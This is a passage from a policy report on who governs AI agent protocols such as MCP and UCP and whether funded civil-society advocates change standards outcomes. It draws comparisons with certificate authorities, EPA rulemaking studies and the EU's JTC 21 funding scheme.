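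Consumer Reports, the American non-profit that tests products, joined the Agentic AI Foundation as an Associate member in May. The Center for Democracy and Technology, which had proposed the late compromise over EME at the W3C, joined on the same terms in August, according to the Linux Foundation's *Agentic AI Foundation Welcomes 57 New Members* (2026). They are unusual, because most of the 51 organisations that became Associates in the three rounds of new members announced between May and October were universities, laboratories, government bodies or technical non-profits. CERN, the US Army and Consumer Reports have no voting rights in the foundation.

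Consumer Reports said that technical standards set now will determine whose interests agents serve, and that it wanted "public-interest technologists at the table". It also praised the foundation's model for keeping these technologies out of the control of a handful of companies. This is a real benefit, because before December 2025 Anthropic could have changed MCP's licence or stopped maintaining it, and other companies would have hesitated to build on a protocol that a rival owned.

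Associates have gained a little since April 2026, when the Agentic AI Foundation's fee page, *Members*, did not mention a right to propose working groups. In June, Pineda (2026) wrote in *A Stronger Voice*, on the foundation's blog, that when an organisation sees where agentic AI should go, "we want them holding the pen". The October version of the fee page still lists the right to chair a working group only for paying members.

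Non-profits can buy membership, though. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the risks of advanced AI, joined as a Silver member in February (Agentic AI Foundation (2026)). Silver membership costs an organisation with fewer than 100 employees $10,000 a year, including the fee for joining the Linux Foundation. A consumer group of that size could become eligible to chair the group on agentic commerce for that sum, which is probably less than it would spend on the chair's time.

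The Gates Foundation went further and joined as a Gold member. Linux Foundation's *Agentic AI Foundation Welcomes the Gates Foundation* (September 2026) announced that Gates Foundation adviser Matt Vasey would join the board to bring in the needs of underserved communities and low-income countries. The Gates Foundation also promised to help people from across Africa attend a developers' meeting in Nairobi. One board member is now responsible for considering people who can't pay for a seat, but he answers to a charity in Seattle, and those communities did not choose him.

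### Who can change MCP's text

The board doesn't write the protocols. Each project has its own rules, and those of MCP give the most power to two people.

The Model Context Protocol's governance document describes a hierarchy. Maintainers look after particular parts of the project. Core maintainers meet every two weeks, vote on proposals and can overrule maintainers by majority. Lead maintainers can veto any decision and appoint or remove core maintainers. The document describes the lead maintainer role as "benevolent dictator for life", a term used in open-source projects.

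Only lead maintainers can propose a change to these rules, and two-thirds of the core maintainers and the Linux Foundation's legal entity for such projects must approve it. A core maintainer who wanted to limit the lead maintainers' power would have to persuade one of them to propose the change, and the lead maintainers could dismiss that core maintainer at any time.

Formally, companies have no seats in the governance of the Model Context Protocol (MCP). David Soria Parra, who helped invent MCP at Anthropic, proposed this rule in July 2025. He argued in *Model Context Protocol Governance* (Soria Parra, 2025) that individual membership would put the protocol's integrity ahead of corporate interests, continue when members changed employers, and prevent capture by any single organisation.

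In practice, both lead maintainers work for Anthropic. Model Context Protocol's *Maintainer update* (2026) announced in April that Den Delimarsky, who had moved to Anthropic from Microsoft, would be a lead maintainer alongside Soria Parra. The six other core maintainers include Paul Carleton of Anthropic, Nick Cooper of OpenAI and Clare Liguori of Amazon Web Services. The IETF has a similar principle that people take part as individuals, but it caps how many members of its nominating committee may share an employer, whereas MCP has no employer cap.

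Anthropic's interests don't decide everything. The lead maintainers know the design better than anyone and are expected to explain their decisions in public, and a veto can stop bad ideas as well as good ones. The licence also lets anyone copy MCP and develop their own version. But a version that ChatGPT and Claude didn't support would have few users, so OpenAI and Anthropic have influence that no governance document gives them.

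The best example is MCP Apps, an extension that lets a tool show its own forms and dashboards inside a conversation with an AI assistant. OpenAI and Anthropic developed it together, building on OpenAI's software and a community project. Nalley writes that ChatGPT, Claude and Microsoft's Visual Studio Code all adopted it at its launch in January 2026. Developers can now write one interface for several assistants. A shop could also use it to show a checkout of its own design in a window that the user associates with the assistant.

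### How an outsider could propose a change

Anyone can propose a significant change to the Model Context Protocol (MCP) by submitting a Specification Enhancement Proposal (SEP). Under the project's *Governance for MCP* (2025), the proposer posts the SEP on GitHub, maintainers regularly review new proposals, and one of them must sponsor it. Soria Parra's rules add that somebody must build a working version before a change becomes final, so a consumer group proposing a change would also need a programmer.

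The Model Context Protocol's *Working Group Charter Template* gives newcomers some protection. Working group leaders must publish notes within 48 hours and actively recruit people with different perspectives. They can close a proposal that doesn't fit the roadmap, but they must record why, and the author can appeal to the core maintainers.

Gaining any power over the text takes longer. Under the Model Context Protocol's *Contributor Ladder*, becoming a maintainer requires at least six months as a recognised member of the project, and becoming a core maintainer normally requires another six as a maintainer. The lead maintainers can also appoint a core maintainer directly, so they could have someone speaking for users in the fortnightly votes by the next meeting.

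Some proposals that protect users have succeeded. Applications had begun to offer one-click installation of tools that run on the user's computer, and a malicious link could use this feature to run hidden commands. SEP-1024, which Delimarsky wrote, requires the application to show the exact command and get the user's approval before running it. Other accepted changes improve how applications prove their identity and limit the permissions they request. All of these are security measures, which vendors also want because widespread hacks would harm every company that sells agents.

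No consumer organisation is known to have submitted its own proposal through the process, so there is no refusal to examine. It would be harder to win acceptance for rules that burden vendors, such as a standard history of the agent's actions that the user can read, or a single button that revokes every permission. Because proposals and objections are mostly public, a refusal would leave the kind of record that Carpenter and Moss ask for.

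### Other places where the rules are made

Consumer groups that follow only the Agentic AI Foundation will miss much of what affects shoppers. The Universal Commerce Protocol (UCP) has a separate council, which began with Google, Shopify, Etsy, Target and Wayfair. Amazon, Meta, Microsoft, Salesforce and Stripe joined in April 2026 (Universal Commerce Protocol (2026)). All ten members sell goods, run platforms or process payments. The council publishes minutes, and *UCP Tech Council Expands*, a post on dev.to, quotes a discussion in which the council called returns an "incredibly complicated domain". Returns matter a great deal to shoppers, but nobody on the council represents shoppers and can explain what goes wrong with returns.

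| Venue | What it does for agents | Who decides | What a consumer group can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| MCP project | Connects agents to tools and data | Core maintainers, subject to the lead maintainers' veto | Submit a proposal and find a sponsor |
| UCP council | Rules for shopping through agents | Ten companies | Read the minutes and suggest changes to the text |
| FIDO Alliance | Proof of who authorised an agent, and payments | Its members | Join as a member |
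| IETF | Ways for bots to prove to websites who runs them | Rough consensus | Take part free, on the same terms as any engineer |
| W3C community groups | Early work, such as ways for web pages to offer functions to agents | Nobody yet; these groups can't issue standards | Join free |
| NIST, the US standards institute | Research, guidance and meetings on agent security and identity | NIST | Answer its requests for comment |

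The FIDO Alliance formed a group in April 2026 to develop rules for how people delegate actions to agents. Its first chairs came from CVS Health, Google and OpenAI, and its first vice-chairs from Amazon, Google and Okta. The IETF's Web Bot Auth working group, formed in 2025, is developing signatures that crawlers and agents can attach to their requests. In a W3C community group, engineers from Google and Microsoft have been working on WebMCP, which would let a web page offer a function such as "search flights" directly to an agent in the browser.

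NIST started its AI Agent Standards Initiative in February 2026. The initiative supports industry-led standards and open-source protocols, and it asked for public comments on agent security and how agents should identify themselves. A consumer group can comment as easily as a company can, and NIST has no product to sell. But NIST doesn't control any of the protocols, and it has no vote in the Agentic AI Foundation, which it joined as an Associate in October.

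Google created the A2A and AP2 protocols, sits on the board of the Agentic AI Foundation and on the UCP council, and holds two posts in FIDO's group. It can raise a concern in whichever body it is most likely to succeed. A consumer group with one technologist has to choose one body, and may find that the companies have already settled the question in another. The overlap also helps users, because engineers who attend several of these groups can keep the protocols compatible.

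### How browser makers came to police website certificates

Users had no vote in an earlier system of online trust either, yet it improved because some powerful companies had reasons to protect them.

When someone visits a bank's website, the browser checks a certificate from a company, called a certificate authority, that vouches that the site belongs to the bank. Website owners pay the authorities, so authorities compete to issue certificates quickly and cheaply. If an authority is careless, the victims are visitors who have never heard of it. In 2011 an intruder broke into DigiNotar, a Dutch authority, and issued a false certificate for Google's sites, which somebody used to spy on people in Iran. Browser makers stopped trusting DigiNotar's certificates, and the company went bankrupt within weeks.

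Certificate authorities and browser makers write the rules for web certificates together in the CA/Browser Forum, which they founded in 2005. A proposal needs two-thirds of the votes from authorities and a majority of the votes from "certificate consumers", the forum's term for browser makers and similar companies, such as Apple and Google. Outsiders can join discussions as "interested parties" but cannot vote.

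In 2019 Google proposed cutting the maximum lifetime of a certificate from 825 days to 398. A certificate normally works until it expires, so a shorter lifetime limits the damage if a thief gets the key or a domain changes hands. All seven browser-side members that voted supported the change. The certificate authorities, whose customers would have to renew more often, rejected it by 20 votes to 11.

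Apple then announced that its Safari browser would refuse new certificates valid for more than 398 days from September 2020, and other browser makers followed. An authority could still sell longer certificates, but nobody would buy one that didn't work in Safari or Chrome. Apple first proposed a much steeper cut in October 2024, and in April 2025 the forum voted on a version that lowers the limit to 47 days by 2029. This time 25 authorities voted in favour, none voted against, and five abstained.

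Browser makers achieved a great deal through their power to refuse certificates, though their vote in 2019 achieved nothing. They used that power well because people blame the browser, or at least stop using it, when a fake bank site gets through. But they also have their own interests. Google runs a certificate authority as well as a browser, and the burden of frequent renewals falls on website owners, who have no vote. In the EME dispute, the same companies left users less well protected when protecting security researchers would have exposed the companies' own modules.

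### Does anyone play the browsers' part for agents?

The makers of AI assistants are the obvious candidates to govern these protocols, since they decide which tools and shops an assistant can reach. OpenAI or Anthropic could refuse to connect to a payment service that loses customers' data, and probably would, because fraud carried out through an assistant would damage the assistant's reputation.

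The comparison with browsers does not hold for an assistant's loyalty to its user. A browser maker judges certificates that other companies issue, but an assistant's maker would be judging itself on whether its assistant recommends the best kettle or the one that earns a commission. Competition might punish a disloyal assistant in the long run, but a shopper can notice a warning about a fake website much more easily than a slightly worse kettle.

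Card networks and banks can refuse payments, and they have good reason to stop fraud because they often refund the victims. They have less reason to object when an agent that really is acting for a customer buys something foolish, particularly if the law treats the payment as authorised.

Shops can turn agents away too, although their motives are often mixed. In November 2025, Amazon sued the AI company Perplexity to keep its shopping agent out of Amazon's store, saying the agent put customers' security at risk. Perplexity replied that Amazon wanted people to keep seeing its advertisements, and both companies may have been right. Different companies protect users from different dangers, and nobody who can refuse an agent has a strong reason to check whether it serves the person who sent it.

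### Registries and certifiers

Agents need a way to find each other before they can work together. Under A2A, each agent can publish an Agent Card, which describes the agent's skills and how to connect to it. The card can carry a digital signature, which shows that nobody has altered the card but not that the agent is honest or competent.

Jones and Blount explain that A2A does not impose a single worldwide registry. An organisation can use a public catalogue, run its own or enter agents' addresses by hand. MCP's maintainers run a registry of tools, which checks that a publisher controls the name it uses but leaves others to check whether the tool is safe. This avoids an equivalent of ICANN, with one body in charge of every name, but users depend on whichever catalogue their assistant's maker has chosen.

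Companies that sell domain names see an opportunity in identifying agents. GoDaddy, the largest registrar, joined the Agentic AI Foundation as a Gold member in May 2026, and VeriSign, which runs .com, joined as a Silver member. Jared Sine of GoDaddy said in the Linux Foundation's announcement that agents need a verifiable identity tied to a real organisation, and that the industry solved this problem for websites decades ago. GoDaddy has built a registry, the Agent Name Service, that ties agents to domain names. If most shops required agents to be listed in a registry like this, agent makers would depend on the registry's owner, as charities depend on the registry for .org.

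Certification could go beyond identity and test how agents behave. AIUC-1, a scheme from an American insurance start-up, certifies agents for companies that want to buy them, and FIDO may certify products that follow its new specifications. Consumer Reports is working on a test that would matter more to shoppers, through a project with Stanford's Digital Economy Lab on agents that are "loyal by design", meaning they act in the consumer's best interests even when money is involved (Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Loyal Agents*).

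Consumer Reports' *A Trust Governance Layer for AI Agents* describes a workshop on a proposed "Loyal Agent" mark. Participants discussed whether a loyal agent only has to avoid harming its user or must actively advance the user's interests, as a trustee must. Some favoured a three-tier standard, while others wanted a simpler pass-or-fail one. They considered having Consumer Reports lead the certification, founding a new professional association or copying the B Corp movement, which certifies companies on their social record.

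A mark alone would probably have little effect, judging by website certificates. For years, browsers showed a company's name in green if it had passed stricter checks for a more expensive certificate. Google and Mozilla removed the name from the address bar in 2019, after research found that people didn't notice when it was missing. A loyalty mark would probably work better if a card network or a large shop refused agents that lacked it, as browsers refuse bad certificates. Consumer Reports would also have to decide who pays for the testing. If agent makers paid, as websites pay certificate authorities, the certifier would depend for income on the companies it might need to fail.

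## Does taking part change what is decided?

Consumer Reports can join the Agentic AI Foundation's working groups but has no vote there. Whether this will help shoppers depends on how much a non-voting participant can change. Most of the evidence comes from US government agencies, where researchers can compare a proposed rule with the final one. Studies of standards bodies have looked much more closely at who takes part than at what those participants changed.

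### Attending, commenting, drafting and voting

An organisation can participate in four ways: attending, speaking or commenting, writing the text, and holding a vote or veto. It can do any of these without the others, but people often treat them as the same thing.

Attendance is the easiest part of participation to count because most bodies keep lists. It shows who had a chance to influence a decision. Xavier and colleagues used a Gini index to measure how unevenly W3C members take part. The index is 0 if every organisation sends the same number of people and close to 1 if one organisation sends almost all of them. It was 0.44 in groups without a charter and 0.68 in groups with one, which include those that write standards. The researchers say that sending many people can create an impression of broad support, but that editing and chairing, which a head count doesn't measure, may matter too.

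Comparing comments with the final text shows whether each side got what it asked for. *When Will They Listen?*, a Mercatus Center study of American rules with a large economic impact, found that agencies made changes on 42% of the issues commenters raised. Requests to clarify the wording succeeded more than half the time, significantly more often than requests to change the policy. Similarly, critics of EME at the W3C won clearer wording but not the covenant.

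Authorship shows who shaped the wording, especially in the first draft. Wagner, Barnes and Peters (2011), in *Rulemaking in the Shade*, quote a company official who spent about nine months leading work on a 300-page draft regulation. The company gave the draft to the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) before the agency had really begun its own work, and the official said it had "a tremendous impact". Drafting and attendance can also follow different trends. Zhang and colleagues found that fewer IETF organisations wrote drafts and RFCs over time, although the total number taking part was stable.

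Votes are the easiest form of influence to record, but a vote changes the result only if the count is close or the voter can find allies. A veto gives more influence because its holder can stop a decision alone. Some vetoes are informal, such as an unanswered objection in a body that needs consensus. Others depend on an earlier step. In the United States, a group generally can't challenge a rule in court unless it commented on the proposal, so a comment may preserve the right to sue even if it persuades nobody at the agency.

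### What studies of American agencies found

US federal agencies usually have to publish a proposed rule, invite comments and respond to the important ones before making the rule final. In *A Bias Towards Business?*, Yackee and Yackee (2006) studied more than 30 rules from 1994 to 2001 and almost 1,700 comments on them. They found that business commenters had an important influence on the final rules, while other commenters did not. Business influence also grew with business's share of the comments.

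This contradicted earlier studies, which had found less influence. One possible reason is that the rules the Yackees studied attracted little attention, with about 42 comments each. Obscure rules are probably a better guide to technical standards than famous ones, since few people outside the industry read technical standards either.

Wagner, Barnes and Peters followed 90 EPA rules on toxic air pollution from the agency's first contacts with interested groups to the changes it made after publication. Each rule covered one industry, such as boat building or coke ovens. Law students went through the EPA's records and sorted the contacts by date, type and source.

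The EPA spent an average of almost four years preparing each proposal. In that time it recorded 84 informal contacts per rule with industry, nine with state governments and 0.7 with public interest groups. Another 86 exchanges with industry followed the agency's formal requests for information. The EPA had good reason to make these requests, because the law required it to base its limits on the cleanest plants in each industry, and the companies had the figures.

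Public interest groups did a little better after a proposal was published. They sent an average of 2.4 comments per rule, compared with 35 from industry. They commented on fewer than half of the rules, while industry commented on all of them.

Each rule raised about 22 significant issues, and the researchers found that the EPA made changes on 13 of them. About 83% of the changes weakened the rule. The EPA rejected about a third of the requests to weaken a rule and more than half of the requests to strengthen one. It made more weakening changes when industry sent more comments, with a correlation of 0.56, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one.

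Environmental groups were much more effective in court. The EPA issued 66 of the 90 rules under court-ordered deadlines, which the researchers attribute mainly to lawsuits by these groups. Judges ruled on the content of six rules, and environmental groups won challenges to five of them. These wins suggest that some of the rules were weaker than Congress had required, but the groups presumably chose their strongest cases, so their success rate can't be generalized to all 90 rules.

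Bargaining continued after the EPA published a final rule. The agency later revised 70% of the rules at least once, mostly without inviting comments again. Wagner and colleagues also describe an earlier EPA rule on preserving wood, which drew comments from 267 individuals and groups. Greenpeace and the Environmental Defense Fund won some points in the comments but didn't join the lawsuits that followed, and the settlement undid some of their gains. An advocate who leaves a standards committee when the text is published runs a similar risk at the first revision.

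Allies can help groups that have little influence alone. The host of Niskanen Center's *How Bureaucrats Make Good Policy* summarises research by Maraam Dwidar, who found that agencies do change rules in response to comments, especially those from coalitions of different kinds of organisations. A consumer group may therefore gain more by signing a letter with small shops and banks than with ten other consumer groups.

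### What studies of standards bodies found

A government agency listens to others and then writes its own rules, but participants in a standards body write the text themselves, so taking part in a standards body might matter more. Winzen and Weyrauch tested one part of this idea at the IETF in *Leaders and participation in transnational internet governance*. They coded 31,899 attendance records from 27 meetings between 2008 and 2017 and compared them with the people who wrote the 3,308 RFCs published since 2008.

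Countries that sent more people to meetings wrote more RFCs about two years later. Even with the United States excluded, attendance accounted for 70% to 80% of the variation in authorship between countries. Among the nine countries where attendance had changed most, the link with authorship was clear in six, weaker in Japan and absent in Germany and the United Kingdom.

This is good evidence that attending and drafting go together, but it doesn't establish which causes the other, because an engineer who has written a draft will often go to a meeting to defend it. The study compares countries, so it can't show whether a privacy advocate at the IETF achieves more than one who stays at home. Winzen and Weyrauch make no strong causal claims and point out that writing a document isn't the same as influencing a decision.

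The researchers also suggest that leaders attract more people like themselves, because working group chairs tell colleagues and contacts how the IETF works. Countries with five or more chairs tended to have 15 to 20 extra participants at each meeting. The pattern was less consistent once the researchers allowed for lasting differences between countries.

Because chairs judge consensus, it matters how they are chosen. *Competition for Leadership Positions in Standards Development Organizations* (Baron and Kanevskaia, 2021) uses records on 43,209 people to compare how people become chairs at the IETF and at 3GPP, which writes mobile phone standards. Experience and expertise mattered most in both. Working for a leading company also improved a person's chances at the IETF, where everyone officially takes part as an individual, but had no significant effect at 3GPP, where people openly represent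 member organisations.

One explanation is that 3GPP has rules to balance the companies. A group's chair and vice-chair normally can't come from the same region or group of companies. The IETF has no such rule for its working group chairs. But the two bodies differ in many other ways, and two cases can't show which difference matters. The research centre behind the study receives funding from Qualcomm and Intel, which both have large interests in mobile standards.

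The best causal evidence comes from the IETF, where a randomly drawn nominating committee chooses most of the leaders. Chance decides how many women sit on the committee each year, so researchers can compare years without worrying that a more progressive IETF had picked more women for it. *Representation is Not Sufficient for Selecting Gender Diversity* (Baron, Ganglmair and colleagues, 2024) found that committees with more women appointed more women, but only after the organisation had taken steps to make members aware of the benefits of diversity. The effect of having more women on the committee therefore depended on the attitudes around them. Because the study covers appointments, it is only suggestive about whether user advocates can change technical texts.

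None of these studies measures whether user advocates improve a standard. The Harvard study of public comments at ICANN came closest, but it covered only four decisions in detail.

### Why cause is hard to establish

Groups choose where to take part, so their success rate can be a misleading measure of their influence. *Policy Influence*, a study of public pressure campaigns on American agencies, suggests that organisers may launch campaigns partly according to their chances of success. Advocates' success rate will be high if they join only the committees where they expect to win, even if they change nothing, and low if they join only when a disaster is coming, even if they prevent the worst.

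The EPA made more changes in industry's favour to air pollution rules on which public interest groups had sent more comments. Wagner and colleagues argue that both sides commented more on the same rules, and that the changes followed industry's comments. A simple comparison can therefore mislead, by suggesting that public interest groups' comments helped industry.

Drafters also anticipate objections. If the EPA proposed stricter limits than it wanted because it expected to make concessions, the 83% figure would overstate what industry gained. Wagner and colleagues doubt that the EPA did this, because courts consider each objection separately and give an agency no credit for compromising elsewhere. The figure could also understate industry's gains, since 84 informal contacts with industry may have softened a proposal before anyone outside could read it. In a standards committee, an engineer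 might leave out a clause because a consumer advocate would object, and nobody would record the advocate's influence.

Researchers also have to decide which changes helped whom. The EPA's summaries generally didn't name commenters, so the researchers assumed that changes weakening a rule came from industry. They could not reliably separate big changes from small ones. When two students coded the same material, their agreement was well below 0.75 on some measures and only 0.36 for changes that strengthened a rule.

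### Comparing the episodes

The table compares eleven disputes and decisions from the internet, web, European and agent bodies. "Advocates" here means civil society organisations and, in one case, the directors users elected to ICANN's board.

| Episode | Did advocates attend? | Did they speak or comment? | Did they draft? | Did they have a vote or veto? | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Users did well** | | | | | |
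| TLS 1.3, IETF | Yes | Yes | No; the banks' side wrote the two disputed drafts | Objectors could prevent consensus | Stronger encryption stayed |
| Location trackers, IETF | Yes | Yes | Yes, on the threats to victims | No formal votes | Engineers designed for abusive partners as well as strangers |
| Sale of .org, ICANN | No formal role | Yes, in a public campaign | No | No; ICANN's board had a veto | Board refused the sale |
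| EN 18286, JTC 21 | Yes | Yes | Contributed | No; the Commission could refuse to cite it | Standard written to fit the AI Act, not copied from ISO/IEC 42001 |
| Certificate lifetimes, CA/Browser Forum | No known role | No known role | No | No; browser makers could refuse certificates | Shorter, safer lifetimes |
| **Users did badly** | | | | | |
| .org price caps, ICANN | Not in the contract talks | Yes, in thousands of comments | No | No | ICANN removed the cap |
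| End of user elections, ICANN | Yes | Yes | Proposed an amendment | Five votes on the board | Amendment failed; elections ended |
| EME, W3C | Yes | Yes | Wrote the covenant, not the standard | One vote per member | Standard published without the covenant |
| Do Not Track, W3C | Yes | Yes | Negotiated the text | Could block a weak rule, not tracking | No effective rule |
| **Undecided** | | | | | |
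| AI Preferences, IETF | Yes, on different sides | Yes | Yes, one of two editors | Could delay the text | Four companies launched their own signal |
| MCP and the Agentic AI Foundation | Two groups joined in 2026 | Open to them | No known proposal | No | Too early to judge |

In the nine settled episodes, users did not do well more often when their advocates took part. Advocates attended and spoke in six episodes, and users did well in three of them. Advocates had no formal part in the other three, and users did well in two. This doesn't show that attending is useless, because advocates may have gone to the harder disputes. But it does show that a seat doesn't guarantee a good outcome, and the certificate lifetimes episode shows that users can do well when their advocates have no seat.

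Formal votes look no better. Advocates could vote in two of the settled episodes and lost both times, as a minority normally does.

In all five good outcomes, someone with the power to decide wanted roughly what users needed. Browser makers had their own reasons to defend TLS 1.3 and shorten certificate lifetimes, and Apple and Google needed to address stalking. In the bad outcomes, the most powerful participants either opposed the advocates or had little reason to support them.

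The pattern is plausible but could easily result from how the cases were selected. These disputes became well known because they involved conflict and somebody kept a record. An advocate who quietly gets one clause corrected rarely makes the news, so the table probably understates what ordinary attendance achieves. Powerful allies are also easier to identify once the result is known, and advocates may have helped to win some of them over. For example, campaigners were already fighting the sale of .org when California's attorney general intervened.

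The location tracker case is the best evidence that advocates themselves made a difference, because the IETF chair described their influence. Agent protocols may be more comparable to bodies where advocates could speak but not block decisions. According to *From TCP/IP to MCP* (2026), decision-making at the Agentic AI Foundation and MCP is centralised in a few industry representatives, so an advocate would need to persuade one of them.

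### A better test

A funder could learn much more about whether advocates change decisions by assigning them at random. Suppose twenty working groups are starting on standards that affect consumers, and the funder can pay for advocates in ten of them. If it chose the ten by lot, advocates would be as likely to join a hard committee as an easy one, and apart from the advocates, the two sets of groups would differ only by chance.

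Before the draw, consumer lawyers and engineers would agree on ten protections each standard should contain. For a payment protocol, one might be that a spending permission must expire. Readers who don't know which groups received an advocate would score the first draft and the final text, giving each protection two points if it is required, one if it is recommended and none if it is missing.

In this invented example, each score is an average out of 20:

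| | First draft | Final text | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Groups with an advocate | 6 | 12 | +6 |
| Groups without one | 6 | 9 | +3 |

The estimated effect of an advocate is 6 − 3 = 3 points. Subtracting the 3-point change in groups without advocates removes the effect of anything that would have improved all the standards anyway, such as a new consumer law. Counting only the groups with advocates would have doubled the apparent effect.

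With only twenty groups, the test could detect only a large effect. Members may attend more than one group and carry an advocate's ideas into a group without one, which would make the advocates look less effective than they were. The committee might also change its first draft if it knew an advocate was coming, so the funder should collect that draft before announcing the draw. A log of every proposal the advocates made, with the group's response, would help explain the result.

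If a funder can't justify leaving ten groups without help, it could place advocates in half of them immediately and in the rest two years later, then compare the texts the groups write during those two years. The IETF would be the easiest place to try this because its drafts and mailing lists are already public. JTC 21 would have to give the researchers its working drafts and let them publish the scores.

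## Would paying for civil-society seats solve the problem?

The European Union has paid advocates to take part in standards work for years, although it doesn't choose them by lot. Its grants create funded seats, which are places in a standards or governance body whose holders are paid to represent people who could not afford a seat. JTC 21 is the scheme's first large test on AI.

### How the EU scheme works

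*Regulation (EU) No 1025/2012*, which governs European standardisation, requires CEN, CENELEC and ETSI to help small firms, consumers, environmental groups and workers take part effectively. It also allows the Commission to finance a European organisation for each of these four interests, on conditions listed in Annex III.

Each organisation must be non-profit and independent of governments, and its statutes must commit it to standards work. It must also have a mandate from national groups in at least two-thirds of member states, currently 18 of 27. The organisations representing consumers, workers and the environment must be independent of industry as well.

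In its February 2026 reply to the Ombudsman, the European Commission reported the average yearly grants for all standards work, not only AI.

| Organisation | Speaks for | Average grant a year | Part in JTC 21 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SBS | Small firms | €1.65 million | Convenes the group on risk and quality management |
| ANEC | Consumers | €1.37 million | Has experts in all five working groups |
| ECOS | The environment | €833,000 | Monitors the work but seems to take little part in technical discussions |
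| ETUC | Workers | €366,000 | Chairs the inclusiveness group and works in several others |

That comes to about €4.2 million a year. SBS receives 39% of it, although it represents businesses. Small firms' interests are more diffuse than those of Microsoft or Google, and they need help to attend. But a small firm that sells AI software may side with the large ones against a costly safeguard. The three organisations that count as civil society share the rest, about €2.6 million.

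The scheme provides access as well as money. ECOS's *Greater civil society and SME inclusion in international standardisation* (2025), written with CEN, CENELEC and others, explains that the four organisations can join any CEN or CENELEC technical committee or working group without applying. They are observers in the committees, but in the working groups, where experts write the text, their experts have the same rights as the others.

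Civil-society groups such as ANEC can give an opinion on a finished draft but have no vote. Since a 2022 amendment to the EU's standardisation Regulation, only representatives of national bodies may take the main decisions on standards that the Commission has requested, including whether to adopt them. Legislators were mainly worried about foreign companies voting in ETSI, but the amendment also means that ANEC could not get a vote on an AI Act standard unless the law changed.

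Their rights are much weaker at ISO and IEC, the international bodies. An outside organisation has to apply separately to each committee it wants to follow, the committee votes on the application, and a successful applicant can comment but not vote. According to ISO's figures, consumer interests make up less than 1% of the stakeholders in its technical bodies.

This matters in Europe because about 40% of the harmonised standards that EU law relies on are identical or nearly identical to ISO or IEC texts. CEN and CENELEC adopt those texts under private agreements with ISO and IEC, and the Regulation's duties on participation don't cover those agreements. An advocate with full rights in a European working group may therefore receive a text that an international committee has already finished, as happened with ISO/IEC 42001.

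### What the money has achieved

The European Commission evaluated the Regulation in the summer of 2025. According to its summary for the Ombudsman, the evaluation found that EU funding covered most of the four organisations' costs and grew between 2015 and 2023 as more laws came to rely on standards. Over the same period the organisations did more technical work, policy work and outreach. They still struggled to contribute to international standards, and they thought patchy participation at national level reduced their influence in Europe. The evaluation attributed these problems to the length and cost of the process, the way standards bodies govern themselves, and a lack of skills.

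These findings show that the organisations can pay for what they do, but not whether they can do enough or whether any standard became better for users. The Commission was also evaluating its own scheme.

KAN (2025), a German commission on occupational safety and standards, is a more independent source. It concluded that the grants had given small firms, consumers, trade unions and environmental groups more influence. But KAN adds in the German version of the paper that the four organisations can attend only a limited share of the many meetings that may matter to them.

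On AI, the clearest gain is in who holds posts. ETUC and SBS jointly proposed the inclusiveness group, which JTC 21 created in January 2023. ETUC has chaired it from the start, and ANEC recently became co-chair. By February 2026 the group's newsletter had reached ten editions and about 500 subscribers. SBS's convenorship is a more powerful post, but a convenor must be neutral and can't use the position to argue for small firms.

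ANEC's most ambitious work on AI has depended on outside funding. ANEC's *Ongoing and past projects* describes a task force of nine consumer experts from eight countries, which first met in Brussels in April 2025. The European AI & Society Fund, which pools money from private foundations, paid for it. The experts received training in standards work, met officials from the Commission's AI Office, and were to follow JTC 21 at national and European level. ANEC also received funding to train civil-society groups and prepare a fundamental-rights checklist that they could use to test draft standards during the public enquiry. The Mercator Foundation financed a project on AI standards that ANEC ran with BEUC, the European federation of consumer organisations, from 2022 to 2024.

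The task force was well designed. Its countries included Germany, Italy and Spain, whose votes are among the most heavily weighted in CEN and CENELEC, so its members could try to influence the mirror committees as well as the working groups. But foundations usually fund projects for only a year or two, and the standards will need revision long after that. ANEC also needed private money to put extra experts on the standards for one of the EU's most prominent laws, which suggests that public funding falls short.

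### The October 2026 proposal

On 6 October 2026 the Commission proposed a regulation to replace the one from 2012, according to The Brussels Times' *EU proposal aims to slash standard-setting time amid innovation pressures* (2026). Its main aim is to develop standards faster. EUbusiness' *EU to strengthen standards development to improve EU competitiveness* (2026) reports that the Commission expects the average time to develop a standard to fall from six years to four. The regulation would set clearer deadlines, accept interim documents to help show conformity, make more use of specifications written elsewhere, and let other standards organisations help with urgent or specialised work. The European Parliament and national governments still have to agree on the text.

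The proposal would strengthen the duties of European and national standards bodies to ensure that small firms, civil society, academics and public authorities can take part effectively. It would also add transparency and accountability requirements and create public repositories where anyone could read harmonised standards for free, as the Court of Justice's 2024 ruling implies. The duty on national bodies could matter most, because few advocates sit on the committees that decide countries' votes.

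EUbusiness's account of the proposal mentions no votes for the four organisations. *New Standardisation Regulation* (2026), a press release on EUbusiness from SBS and two other small-business associations, says the current framework for including stakeholders is "broadly upheld". If so, the four organisations' opinions would presumably still have the "limited teeth" that ETUC complained of in January.

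The small-business associations were more worried about funding. They read the proposal as limiting the funded organisations to standards that the Commission has requested in support of EU law. If they are right, the scheme would still cover the AI Act standards, but might not cover work on an ISO text that the Commission had not yet requested. That would exclude advocates from the first drafting of many harmonised standards. The associations admit that the proposal doesn't fully explain how this limit would work.

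They also fear that free access will cost standards bodies a lot in lost sales, and that the bodies or the EU will make up for this by spending less on small firms' experts. In December, SBS's *Joint position paper on the proposal for a New Standardisation Regulation* (2026) again welcomed the proposal's aims and called for stronger representation of small firms.

Before the proposal appeared, ANEC supported focused amendments and opposed an overhaul, according to CEN-CENELEC's *ANEC’s position on the Revision of Regulation (EU) 1025/2012*. It warned that faster procedures must not weaken inclusiveness, transparency or quality. It also wanted the Commission to keep final responsibility for checking that harmonised standards respect EU law and fundamental rights, and to set up a permanent multidisciplinary team to do so.

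Industry associations were also wary of a large reform. *A European standardisation system fit for global influence* (2025), from the technology trade association DIGITALEUROPE, argued that the main problems lay in how the Regulation had come to be applied, including delays in citing finished standards. Orgalim, which represents engineering and technology manufacturers, opposed adding more European standards bodies because this would spread industry's experts too thinly.

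Adach (2026), however, welcomed the proposal in *Revision of Standardisation Regulation 1025/2012*, written for OpenForum Europe, which promotes open-source software. Adach expected open-source organisations to benefit significantly. Software communities that already write widely used specifications would find it easier to get those specifications recognised in Europe.

Orgalim's complaint about thinly spread experts applies even more to consumer groups. If the Commission turned to another organisation for a standard on AI agents, Google could send an expert the next week. ANEC has the right to join any working group in CEN and CENELEC, but it would need an equivalent right in the new organisation and another expert to use it.

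### Public money in the United States and Britain

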